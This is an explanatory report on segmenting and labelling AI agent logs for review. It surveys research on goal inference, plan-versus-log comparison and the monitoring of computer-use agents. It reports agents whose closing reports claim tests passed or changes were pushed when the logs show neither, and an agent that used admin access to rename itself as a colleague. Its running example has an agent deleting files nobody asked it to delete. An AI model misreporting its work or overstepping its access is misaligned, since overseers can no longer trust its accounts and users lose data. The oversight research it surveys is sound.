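Treating each call as one activity also means that a step cannot be smaller than a call. If the hotel agent used a single script to move the confirmation and empty the Downloads folder, both operations would be in one activity. No later stage could split them into separate steps, although a carefully written label could still mention both.

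### Different uses need different steps

Other researchers use language models to cut logs into steps for purposes largely unrelated to reading the logs, and each purpose requires steps of a different size.

Steps stored in an agent's memory need to be reusable. In *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent*, Luo, Beechey and colleagues (2026) argue that a single tap reveals too little about progress and that a whole task is too specific to help with a different one. They give a language model the full sequence of actions from a phone agent's run, and the model returns the boundaries of subgoals such as "open the search bar and submit a query". Each subgoal becomes a link in a graph, connecting the screen where it started to the screen where it ended. Similar screens from different runs share a point in the graph, so an agent that reaches a familiar screen can look up what earlier runs tried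 there and whether it worked.

| What the memory stores | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.19% |
| Single actions, in a graph | 38.46% |
| Whole tasks, in a graph | 36.75% |
| Subgoals, in a graph | 45.30% |
| Subgoals, without the graph | 30.77% |

The test had only 13 tasks, so the differences are uncertain. In the last row, subgoals without the graph did worse than no memory, so steps of the right size weren't enough by themselves.

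This kind of memory keeps only the first and last screenshots of each subgoal and a summary of the main pattern of behaviour. That is probably enough to repeat a hotel booking. But if the memory stored events 10 to 12 as "book the room", it might omit the data-sharing pop-up, which would appear in neither the final screenshot nor the summary.

Training an agent requires steps that can share credit for a result. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries tasks and receives rewards, often only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which actions helped. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HISR*, have GPT-4o assign the agent's turns to subgoals. They then train a model to give each segment a reward r, so that the rewards add up to the outcome R of the whole attempt. The training minimises this error:

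L = (R − Σ rᵢ)²

If the hotel booking counted as a success with R = 1, its four steps might receive 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The 0.3 would apply to the whole "file" step, so the deletion would share the credit for saving the confirmation.

How often GPT-4o divided a log varied widely by task. It left 89.3% of attempts undivided in a simulated online shop, where each attempt could last at most ten turns. In two simulations of household chores, which allowed up to 40 turns, it left only 11.5% and 16.9% undivided. It also tended to merge repeated failed attempts at the same subgoal into one segment. Merging them is reasonable for sharing out a reward, but a person reviewing the agent may want to see each failure.

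The segments themselves helped only slightly. In one household simulation, the trained agent succeeded on 83.6% of tasks with rewards for segments and 82.1% with rewards for single turns, a difference of two tasks out of 134. In the other, the rates were 59.1% and 57.9%.

Monitoring an agent while it works calls for fewer, larger steps, because each check costs money. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) let a small, cheap model do most of the work. A larger model checks progress at milestones, which are actions that complete a meaningful part of the task, and takes over if something has gone wrong. It also takes over when the small model seems stuck. On a set of desktop tasks, one such combination succeeded 58.2% of the time at about 5 cents per task, compared with 60.1% and 13 cents for the large model alone.

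To train the program that detects milestones, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label 300 runs and told it to choose only a few milestones in a long run and only the final action in a very short one. It labelled each run five times, and the researchers discarded actions that it had marked only once or twice. Even without these doubtful cases, another labelling pass by GPT-5.2 matched the milestone labels with an F1 of only 77.1%, compared with 92.7% for labels of whether the agent was stuck. The small detector reached 62.0% on milestones and 91.5% on being stuck. Agreeing that an agent is stuck is apparently much easier than agreeing that it has completed part of its task.

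The labelling instructions also require milestones to be at least three actions apart. If GPT-5.2 marked the payment in event 12 of the booking as a milestone, it couldn't also mark event 13 or 14. A detector trained on such labels might trigger a check just after the payment but not after the deletion.

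## How do language models name the intent behind a group of actions?

A language model names a group of actions by reading the events, usually with screenshots, and writing a short description of what the person or agent did or wanted. Suppose a program has already divided the hotel booking into steps, and the step containing events 13 and 14 now needs a name. In that step, the agent files the confirmation PDF and then deletes every PDF in Downloads.

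### Operation, result and purpose

A label can describe the operation, its result or its purpose, and each needs different evidence.

| Label | Wording for events 13 and 14 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Moved one PDF, deleted the rest" | The two events |
| Result | "The confirmation is in the expenses folder, and Downloads has no PDFs" | The contents of both folders afterwards |
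| Purpose | "File the confirmation" | What the agent was trying to achieve |

A reader can check an operation label against the log. Checking a result label requires more evidence, because a delete command can fail, for example if another program has the file open. A screenshot of the folder taken afterwards would show whether the files are gone.

The purpose label goes furthest beyond the evidence. The agent might have wanted to file the confirmation and treated the other PDFs as clutter. It might instead have set out to tidy Downloads and moved the confirmation out first, or wanted to free disk space. The log and the folders would look the same in all three cases. Text the agent wrote while working might help identify the right explanation, but only if the reader can trust it.

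The purpose label is also the only one in the table that leaves out the deletion, because deleting the other files doesn't help achieve that purpose.

### Plan recognition

Researchers built systems to infer purposes from actions long before language models. In plan recognition, which Kautz and Allen formalised in 1986, a system observes a series of actions and infers the plan or goal that explains them. Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) review this work in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*. Early systems used probabilities to choose from a plan library, which is a collection of possible plans and their goals. A later system used a library to interpret video of people preparing meals, where breaking eggs and mixing ingredients might suggest an omelette.

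Suppose a library contains two plans. "File a document" means moving it to the right folder, and "clear out a folder" means moving anything worth keeping and deleting the rest. Event 13 fits both, so the system compares their probabilities:

P(plan | actions) = P(actions | plan) × P(plan) / P(actions)

Suppose 80% of past sessions were filings and 20% were clear-outs, and that all the filings and half the clear-outs included moving a PDF. After event 13, the score for filing is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the score for clearing out is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the probability of filing is 0.8/0.9, or 89%. Suppose also that users moved one PDF and deleted all the others in 1% of filings and 40% of clear-outs. After event 14, the scores are 0.008 and 0.08, and the probability of filing drops to 9%.

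After the deletion, the best explanation is a plan the user never asked for, which is a useful warning. The log is still ambiguous, because an agent that finished filing and then began a separate clear-out would leave the same one. The answer also depends on which plans the library contains. Without the clear-out plan, filing would have been the only candidate, with a probability of 100%.

A language model can write a goal that isn't on any list. But without an explicit list of alternatives, a reader who sees "file the confirmation" can't tell which other goals were candidates.

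### Inferring the goal of a whole recording

Berkovitch and colleagues gave language models recordings of people using websites and phones, and had the models write each person's goal in a sentence. Agents usually do the reverse, producing actions from a given goal. The researchers could therefore reuse datasets made for training agents, with the recorded actions as the input and the original instruction as the correct answer. They used Mind2Web for web tasks and Android in the Zoo for phone tasks.

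One way to compare two goals is to ask whether one satisfies the other. Goal A satisfies goal B if every reasonable way of achieving A also achieves B. For example, "purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh", but not the other way round. Two goals match if each satisfies the other, and match partially if only one does.

Two people who didn't know the datasets wrote goals for 50 recordings from each, and the models' goals came from samples of 100. An annotator compared all the goals with the original instructions.

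| Who wrote the goal | Web: match | Web: partial | Phone: match | Phone: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 13% | 76% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 22% | 57% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 42% | 59% | 19% |

Newer models would probably do better, but the human scores show that a recording doesn't always contain enough information to identify the intent. In one recording, a person had to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such truck was also the cheapest on the page, and nothing the person did indicated that the wheels mattered, so both annotators wrote "book the cheapest truck".

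On the phone recordings, the two annotators' goals matched each other 94% of the time but matched the original instructions only 76% of the time. Annotators can agree on the wrong goal when the recorded actions don't reveal the instruction. For example, if someone is told to turn on WiFi and finds it already on, the recording shows only a visit to the WiFi settings, so both annotators infer that the person wanted to view the settings.

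The models sometimes wrote goals containing details that the person could only have learned while doing the task. If a person wanted recent news about Apple stock, a model might write that the goal was to read one particular article. In the hotel booking, the equivalent would be writing that the user wanted the second hotel in the list, when she had asked only for a refundable room.

These methods also assume that the recording achieves the person's goal, which a reviewer of an agent can't take for granted. Other choices are equally reasonable for working out what a shopper wants but would hide parts of the hotel booking:

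- The prompt instructs models to ignore pop-ups and default dialogs, so the goal would omit the data-sharing consent in event 10.
- The automatic judge's instructions treat "buy", "add to cart" and "check out" as interchangeable, so a label could misstate whether the agent had paid and still match.
- If the reference is "file the confirmation", the label "file the confirmation and delete all PDFs in Downloads" gets only a partial match, because someone could file the confirmation without deleting anything.

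### Describing each screen before naming the goal

A model small enough to run on a phone can keep recordings private, but small models have trouble processing a whole session at once. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two stages.

In the first stage, a model describes one interaction at a time, using the screenshot, the action and the interactions just before and after it. It lists the relevant details on the screen, what the user did and, in a third field called "speculative intent", any guess about why. The system discards this third field. For event 9 of the booking, the model might record that the screen showed cancellation terms and that the agent scrolled through them. A guess that the agent was looking for free cancellation would go in the third field. Cohen and colleagues added the field because models kept offering interpretations,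 and too much speculation could mislead the next stage.

In the second stage, another model reads all the descriptions and writes the overall intent. The researchers fine-tuned this model, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task. At first it invented details, because the original instructions often contained facts missing from the descriptions, and the training examples had therefore taught it to guess. The researchers then used a large language model to remove unsupported details from the training answers.

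BiFact scores each written intent against a reference. It uses a language model to split both into individual facts, then calculates precision, recall and F1 for the facts instead of for boundaries. The table gives BiFact F1 on Mind2Web and on AndroidControl, a set of phone tasks.

| Model | Method | Mind2Web | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | One prompt | 0.659 | 0.594 |
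| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | Fine-tuned on whole sessions | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | Two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B | One prompt | 0.563 | 0.538 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B | Fine-tuned on whole sessions | 0.610 | 0.506 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B | Two stages | 0.623 | 0.608 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | One prompt | 0.730 | 0.634 |

Both small models got their best F1 on both datasets when they used two stages. The smaller Gemini model beat the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mind2Web, but only by 0.022, and scores had a standard deviation of 0.016 when the researchers repeated the scoring.

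Some of the apparent errors come from using the original instructions as the reference. One AndroidControl instruction was to delete all emails from a certain sender, but there weren't any, so nobody could have inferred the goal from the recording. Experts wrote new intents for 100 of the recordings. The two-stage system's F1 rose from 0.596 against the original instructions to 0.701 against the experts' intents.

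The researchers also found that on Mind2Web, the descriptions omitted 16% of the facts in the reference, and the second stage lost 18% of those that remained. The second stage invented 8% of the facts in the final intents. Of the remaining facts in those intents, 20% appeared in the descriptions but not in the reference, so they were either wrong or irrelevant to the instruction.

For an agent's log, that last group could include what a reviewer needs. Suppose the reference contains three facts: something was filed, it was the confirmation, and it went in the expenses folder. A label with only those three facts has a precision of 1, while a label that also mentions the deletion is more complete but has a precision of 3/4.

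Training on such references probably teaches a model to leave out details that the user didn't ask for. Fine-tuning the second stage raised precision from 0.719 to 0.814 but lowered recall from 0.802 to 0.746, and Cohen and colleagues report that the model without fine-tuning was more verbose. The change is an improvement if the aim is to recover the user's request, but the individual descriptions may be more useful to a reviewer.

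### Writing the instruction afterwards

Agents need many examples of instructions paired with actions that carry them out. Researchers can write instructions first and have an agent attempt them, but many are impossible on a given website. In hindsight labelling, the agent acts first, and a language model then writes an instruction that those actions satisfy.

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train browser agents. A language model explores a website while playing a made-up user. After every four actions, a labeller reads descriptions of how the pages changed and writes an instruction that could have produced those changes. Another model scores the fit as 0 or 1. A score of 0 ends the exploration, on the theory that a meaningful long task should begin with meaningful shorter ones. On WebArena's websites, this stopped more than 60% of explorations after 16 actions.

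Training on about 10,000 examples from 20 websites raised a small Llama model's success rate on WebArena from 1.0% to as much as 16.3%, depending on which websites the examples came from. The labels were therefore useful, but they didn't record anyone's purpose, because the explorer hadn't received the instruction that the labeller wrote. Murty and colleagues had a model choose a new action for each screen, because the original actions might not be the best way to follow that instruction.

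*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from single actions. A program clicks, types and scrolls its way through an app, saving a screenshot before and after each action. GPT-4o turns each action into a small instruction, such as "click the dropdown to display options", and then guesses a larger task that might include it, such as "configure application settings".

One click is very weak evidence for that larger task. This does little harm here, because the system then has a model carry out the guessed task from the beginning and uses the new trajectory for training. A judge scores the trajectory from 1 to 5 for completing the task and for avoiding irrelevant actions, and training samples it in proportion to its score R:

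P(trajectory i) = Rᵢ / Σ Rₖ

A trajectory with a score of 5 is five times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 1. With the best of the three models tested, the resulting agent completed 17.41% of tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, compared with 9.82% for the best method that wrote tasks first.

A reviewer can't test a guessed purpose this way. If another agent carried out "file the confirmation", that would show the task is possible, but not that the first agent was doing it when it deleted the files. A hindsight label that includes the deletion, such as "File the confirmation and delete all PDFs in Downloads", describes the events accurately, but because it is written as an instruction, it makes the deletion look like something the user requested.

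More recent work uses people's own explanations. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects software tutorials from video sites and has a language model divide each video into tasks and infer each task's goal from the screen, the application and the narration. The narration helps because presenters often explain why they are clicking something, which an ordinary log doesn't record. *CUA-Master* uses other prompts to reconstruct the individual clicks and keystrokes.

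A verifier then compares the task's title with the reconstructed actions and screenshots. It is instructed to exclude a trajectory from the training data if the title names a goal that the actions "do not perform or visibly complete", even if each action looks plausible. It must also reject trajectories that join unrelated examples or skip essential actions. A short trajectory can pass if it completes a smaller task of its own.

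This check would catch the title "book a hotel and file the confirmation" if the agent had never filed anything. It is less suited to a title that omits actions, because the verifier's explicit rule about titles covers only goals that the actions didn't achieve. The verifier also lists redundant actions, so it might still flag the deletion.

Yu and colleagues' model scored 80.2 on OSWorld Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, up from 54.6 for the model they started with. That gain reflects the whole training process, including tasks the system composed from parts of the tutorials, so it doesn't show how reliable the title check is. The researchers acknowledge that trajectories that pass verification can still contain errors.

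### Summaries of summaries

Some purposes become clear only across many sessions. If a user has an agent click a button on a website, she might be testing the site or running a click farm, which uses fake clicks to defraud advertisers. The click is the same in both cases, but hundreds of sessions together may show which one she is doing.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave its Claude models the ability to operate computers, and it later built a system to monitor how people used this ability. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the system. A language model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (word fragments), though the original can run to hundreds of thousands. The summary includes the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually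 all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern.

The system looks for misuse by people, not mistakes by the agent. Its prompt describes known harms and their severity, and the model assigns each report a level of harm so that staff know which to read. The model is also instructed to flag obvious harms that aren't on the list, and it caught attempts to buy explosive precursors this way. Each report cites some of the original interactions so that a reviewer can check its claims.

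Anthropic's own safeguards staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough for judging harm. Grades of "yes" and "mostly" both counted as passing, and "mostly" allowed minor deficiencies. A summary of the hotel booking could omit the deletion and still be complete enough to show that the user wasn't committing fraud.

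The second-level reports are harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable but give no figure. Staff read each report and, if they agreed that it suggested misuse, looked at the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This can expose false alarms, but it would rarely reveal misuse if the report hadn't suggested any.

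## Should steps come from the agent's own plan or from its log?

Many agents write down what they intend to do before they start. This declared plan already divides the work into named steps, so software could show it to the user instead of grouping events. The methods described so far produce an inferred grouping instead, where a separate program works out the steps from the log. The log is a better basis for checking what an agent did, because the agent may take actions that aren't in its plan. But the plan contains information that the log lacks, so there is a good case for comparing the two.

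Suppose the hotel agent begins by writing this plan:

1. Search for hotels in Leeds
2. Compare cancellation terms
3. Book a refundable room
4. Check that the confirmation allows free cancellation
5. File the confirmation

The log has the same fourteen events as before. The agent never opens the confirmation to check it, and the plan doesn't mention the data-sharing pop-up (event 10) or the deletion of every PDF in Downloads (event 14).

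### The case for each

The main advantage of a plan is that the user can read it before the agent pays for anything, when a misunderstanding is still easy to correct. A program that groups logged events can describe a payment only after the agent has made it, even if it groups the events as they arrive.

A plan also takes little compute, since the agent writes only a few lines, while Jiang and colleagues' system has a language model go through the log several times. The plan contains the agent's stated reasons. "Compare cancellation terms" explains why the agent scrolled down a page in event 9, and a program with only the log would have to guess that reason.

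Those reasons may be incomplete, though, and a plan only describes what the agent intended to do. If the software displays the five planned steps with a tick beside each, the list will include a check that the agent never did and leave out the deletion.

A grouping inferred from the log covers events 10 and 14 whether or not the agent planned them, because the agent doesn't write the log. A vague label can still hide them, but a reader who opens the step will find them. However, the program has to guess at purpose, and it can't easily show that something is missing. No event corresponds to step 4 of the plan, so nothing in the log would lead the program to mention a check.

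### What current products show

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, can both show steps from the agent's plan. Anthropic's documentation page *Todo tracking* describes a to-do list that the model writes for itself. The model creates each item as "pending", changes it to "in progress" when it starts work, and marks it "completed" when it finishes. The "completed" mark therefore means that the model considers the item finished. The model can also delete items it no longer needs, so an abandoned item can disappear from the list, although the deletion request stays in the session's message stream.

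These lists are becoming less common. In September 2025, the software created them automatically for complex tasks with three or more distinct actions, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Todo tracking*. According to the newer version, the list tools are on by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Later models work through long tasks without a written list unless a developer turns the tools on.

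Claude Code can also produce short descriptions of what the agent has just done. HexDocs' *ClaudeCode.Message.ToolUseSummaryMessage*, which documents an unofficial programming library, gives the example "Read 3 files and edited 1 file". Each description includes the identifiers of the tool calls it covers, so an interface could link it to the original events. These descriptions are small steps made from the log, and their labels name the operation but not its purpose. The label for events 13 and 14 might be "Moved 1 file and deleted 23 files", which would make the deletion easy to notice.

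Codex keeps the plan separate from the log. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* explains that each user request starts a "turn", and that every command, file change and tool call in that turn becomes a separate item that an interface can display. The plan arrives in a different message, which HexDocs' *Codex.Events.TurnPlanUpdated* describes as a list of steps marked pending, in progress or completed, with an optional explanation. Neither source mentions a link between a planned step and the items that carried it out.

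*The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), a post on an unofficial blog, reports that OpenAI's developers turned Codex's planning tool off by default on 31 August 2026. The tool had conflicted with outside task trackers, which could show different progress from the plan in Codex. The post also explains that the plan is partly a memory aid for the model, because it records which steps remain when Codex condenses a long conversation. A list written for that purpose may leave out what a reviewer needs to know.

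Other products can display plans in a similar way through the Agent Client Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to user interfaces. Its *Agent Plan* lets agents send their plans to the interface and update them as they work.

### Comparing plans, logs and reports

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares a coding agent's plan, its log and its self-report, the closing message in which the agent tells the user what it did. The data are 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents, containing 355,942 tool calls.

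Prose and tool calls are hard to compare directly, so the researchers converted the plans, tool calls and reports into sequences of six action types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists and other agents) and other. Fixed rules classified the tool calls. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted intended actions from the prose plans and claims from the reports, and the wording of each action or claim determined its type.

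The first measure, divergence, is the share of the plan P that can't be found in the log L in the planned order:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of types that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report R refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / |L|

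Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log:

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Here is a short invented session.

| Record | Actions | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the settings, fix the login code, run the tests, update the manual | Read, write, execute, write |
| Log | Read the settings, read the login code, fix it, search the test files with a shell command, read one test | Read, read, write, execute, read |
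| Report | Fixed the login code, ran the tests, updated the manual | Write, execute, write |

Three of the four planned types occur in the log in the right order, so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Only the claim about the login code matches an action, so omission is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. All three types in the report match the plan, but only two match the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

Not every session had all three records, so the number of sessions varies.

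| Measure | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 2,646 | Mean 0.357 |
| Planned steps abandoned | 2,646 | Mean 27.7% |
| Logged actions that the report referred to | 5,115 | Mean 9.4% |
| Log reconstructed from the report alone | 5,289 | Mean F1 0.202 |
| Repair | 2,327 | Median 0, positive in 38.7% |
| Correlation between divergence and repair | 2,327 | Spearman 0.548 |

For the reconstruction, the language model read only the report and listed the actions that the report implied. The researchers then compared the number of actions of each type with the log. The Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. The positive value means the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log.

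A display that ticks off planned steps and ends with the agent's report could therefore make a session look more orderly than it was. In the same study, one agent reported "All tests pass" although the log contained no test run, and another said it had pushed its changes to a remote server although it had only checked their status.

### How much the numbers show

Much of the omission is unavoidable. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report had four claims, each of which could match only one action. Even if every claim were accurate, such a report could cover at most 4 of the 59 actions, or about 7%. An agent that truthfully wrote "edited all twelve test files" would get credit for only one edit.

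A short report also limits the reconstruction score. If the model lists four actions and all four are correct, F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. A longer list could score higher, but the researchers told the model not to add actions that the report didn't imply. They rejected a similar formula as their main measure of repair because it also penalises short reports.

Which actions a report omits matters more to a reviewer than how many it omits. The log included 1,148 commands of kinds that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. These made up only 0.3% of all actions, and the omission measure gives them the same weight as opening a file. A report that mentioned every deletion but left out every file the agent read would score badly but might be very useful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't report how often these commands were left out.

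Six types are also too few to tell many actions apart. In the invented session, the planned test run matches a text search because both are shell commands. This could happen in the real data too, since the shell commands behind the "All tests pass" claim were all text searches that the researchers counted as "execute". Such matches make agents appear to follow their plans more closely than they did.

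Other errors have the opposite effect. The researchers checked 171 plan steps that the language model had extracted and found that the agent hadn't stated 33 of them. If the agent doesn't carry out one of these steps, it may be counted as abandoned even though the agent never planned it.

The link between divergence and repair is partly built into the formulas. If divergence is 0, the whole plan occurs in the log in order, so any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log. Repair then can't be positive. More generally:

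repair ≤ divergence × |P| / |R|

In the invented session, this limit is 0.25 × 4/3, or 0.33, which equals the repair score. The limit rises with divergence, so some positive correlation would be likely even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and the relationship hardly changed, but that doesn't remove the limit. Recalculating the correlation after swapping reports between similar sessions would give a better idea of how much of it the limit doesn't explain.

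It is also unclear what should count as the plan. In 535 sessions the agent wrote both a task list and prose plans, and the two agreed with an F1 of only 0.275. Task lists usually came early and followed the user's request, while prose plans came later and covered the next few changes to the code. The researchers combined them. If a product displayed only one, the user's picture of the agent's intentions would depend on which it displayed, and the study doesn't show which kind of plan better matches what agents do.

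All the sessions involved coding, and 82.9% came from Claude Code. Fewer than half had a plan that the researchers could recover and compare with a log. In the rest, a display based on plans would have had little or nothing to show. (The researchers also tried to measure how many claims were false, but the model they used for this failed their check, so they draw no conclusion from it.)

### Other evidence on following plans

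Agents also often depart from their plans in experiments with other tasks. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then carry them out, choosing one action at a time. A program checked whether every planned step occurred in the right order, allowing extra actions in between.

| Tasks | Runs that kept the whole plan in order |
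|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 21.5–27.4% |
| Recorded web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28.2–44.6% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12.1–25.4% |
| Working copies of websites (WebArena) | 42.2–67.9% |

The test is strict because one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent with an 85% chance of carrying out each step would complete a six-step plan only 38% of the time. This also helps explain why longer plans did worse. In the household tasks, agents followed every step in 36.5–49.6% of plans with four or five steps, but in only 4.8–21.4% of those with six or seven, across the three models.

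People find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.35). The program agreed with them about as well (0.31 and 0.34), so some of the apparent departures from the plan may depend on interpretation.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied plans that come from an agent's developers rather than from the agent. The researchers analysed 21,120 runs in which agents fixed software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. When the researchers changed the plan to put the fix first, another model, Devstral-small, still reproduced the bug before fixing it.

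Still, all four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped substantially, even though it had followed the plan less closely than the others. Repeating the plan every five actions improved success rates. So a plan can influence what an agent does without accurately describing it.

### Do plans control action?

Researchers debated this question about people long before language models. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) argued that a plan doesn't explain what someone does. She wrote that saying an action accords with a plan only repeats that the action is purposeful, which leaves unexplained how people adjust their actions to particular circumstances. Likewise, putting event 14 under "file the confirmation" doesn't explain why the agent deleted the other PDFs.

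The abstract of *Plans and Situated Actions* contrasts two views. In the first, people understand each other's actions by recognising the plans behind them. In the second, which Suchman defends, people respond to each situation as it arises, and plans derive from that activity. The 1987 book compares a plan to a map, in a passage that Svein (2023) quotes in *Planer og situert handling*. A map helps a traveller, but it would be absurd to claim that it controls her movements.

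Suchman didn't deny that plans exist or matter. According to an introduction to a reprint of *Plans and Situated Actions*, she saw plans as both products of action and resources for it. Vera and Simon replied in 1993, defending the view that people think by processing symbols. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, Vera and Simon argued that plans do control action and that departures from them are exceptions.

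Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich consider their results closer to Suchman's view, because agents routinely departed from their plans. Sessions with more divergence were also no more likely to end with a developer changing the agent's code. This suggests that many departures were harmless or even sensible, as when an agent finds the first hotel full. But plans may still partly control what agents do, since agents carried out most planned steps by the study's measure.

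For an agent, the answer also depends on the software around the model. Oota and colleagues built versions in which a program reads the plan and assigns its steps to the agent, so the plan controls the order of work. With one of the models and a plan structured as a hierarchy of subgoals, this raised success on the household tasks from 48% to 84%.

Software like this can record which planned step was active when each event happened, so no other program needs to infer the boundaries. The steps would still need checking. In more than half of the household tasks, agents with hierarchical plans ran out of their allotted actions before finishing the plan. If the hotel agent deleted the PDFs while "file the confirmation" was active, the software would record the deletion as part of that step.

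### Aligning the plan with the log

Most agents don't have this kind of control, so a program has to match the plan to the log afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing users which planned steps have a matching action and which actions have no planned step. For the hotel booking, the result could look like this.

| Planned step | Matching events |
|---|---|
| Search for hotels in Leeds | 1–5 |
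| Compare cancellation terms | 6–9 |
| Book a refundable room | 11–12 |
| Check that the confirmation allows free cancellation | None |
| File the confirmation | 13 |
| Not in the plan | 10, 14 |

The missing check comes from the plan, and the consent and the deletion come from the log, so neither record alone would have been enough to find all three. The table also shows where to look more closely. For instance, a careful reader who opened events 6 to 9 would see that the agent read the terms of only one hotel, and might doubt that it had compared anything.

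Comparing an agent's log with its plan resembles conformance checking in process mining, which compares a log with a model of normal work. But plans are written in ordinary language, so the program can't simply match event names. It has to decide, for example, whether scrolling through one hotel's terms counts as comparing terms.

Several systems already compare an agent's plan with its log. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a language model finds the plan in an agent's trajectory and reports any planned steps that the agent omitted, reordered or replaced. It then scores the run from 0 to 3. An agent can get a 3 by carrying out every planned step correctly, so the scoring instructions don't require the model to penalise an agent that also deletes something the plan didn't mention.

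Liu and colleagues do count extra work. Their score combines the share of planned phases that occur (coverage), the share that first occur in the planned order (order), and a third measure that falls when the agent does something outside the plan (fidelity):

fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + unplanned phases)

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In the hotel booking, four of the five planned phases occur in order, so coverage and order are both 4/5. If the consent and the deletion count as two unplanned phases, fidelity is 5/7 and compliance is 0.77. If the program instead puts the consent under "book" and the deletion under "file", fidelity rises to 1 and compliance to 0.86. The program therefore has to be able to leave an event out of every planned step, and it shouldn't favour a match just because two events are adjacent.

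Liu and colleagues' program matched two people's classifications almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99 across 320 actions. But the phases were broad and had clear rules, such as counting any change to the application's code as a fix. The sample also contained only actions the program had assigned to one of the four planned phases, so it didn't test whether the program could recognise unplanned work, which a reviewer would most need it to do.

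Aligning the log with the plan can also mark far too many actions as unplanned. Plans in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data typically had six steps, while the logs had 59 actions. Reading four files to fix one bug is ordinary work, even if the plan mentions only the fix. A display could group such actions under the planned step they support, and separately list those that delete something, spend money or share data. In that study, commands that are hard to undo occurred about once every five sessions on average, so a list of the unplanned ones would usually be short.

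The program also has to choose which version of the plan to use. Agents have good reasons to revise their plans, but suppose the hotel agent adds "clear out Downloads" to its list just before the deletion at event 14. The deletion would then match the latest plan but still be unexpected under the plan the user saw at the start. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* has the model judge the original plan and any later plan separately. A display for users could likewise keep each version with the time the agent wrote it.

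If the agent never wrote a plan, a program could align the log with subgoals drawn from the user's request, like those in OSWorld-Pro. But this might not reveal the missing check, because only the agent had said it would make one.

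## What errors does automatic grouping introduce, and which can be caught?

Automatic grouping can put boundaries in the wrong places, assign events to the wrong task, and produce labels that omit or misstate what happened. Fixed rules can catch some of these errors with little effort. Errors in labels are harder to catch, because a person or a program has to compare the wording with the events.

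Suppose a system summarises the hotel booking in three steps.

| Events | Label |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | Found a refundable room |
| 10–12 | Booked the room |
| 13–14 | Filed the confirmation |

The labels match the user's request, but they hide the data-sharing consent (event 10) and the deletion (event 14), and nothing in the log shows that the room is refundable.

### Consequential actions inside larger steps

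Event 10 disappears because of under-segmentation, which merges activities with different purposes. The agent accepted the pop-up on the hotel's site just before clicking Book, so neither the application nor the apparent goal changed. Jiang and colleagues found that merged activities affected about 6% of goals, but they don't report how often the absorbed activity was something like a consent or a payment.

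A step label can sound reasonable and still hide a serious mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only the renaming and the misdirected message, two of its 98 actions, changed anything outside the agent, and a step labeled "contact Alex Turner" would cover both.

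Forced boundaries can prevent this. Before the grouping starts, an ordinary program marks every payment, deletion, consent and change of permissions, and gives each its own step. In the booking, this separates events 10, 12 and 14, but it also leaves events 11 and 13 on their own, so the booking has seven steps instead of four. A display could avoid the extra steps by keeping the original four and listing each marked event under its step's label.

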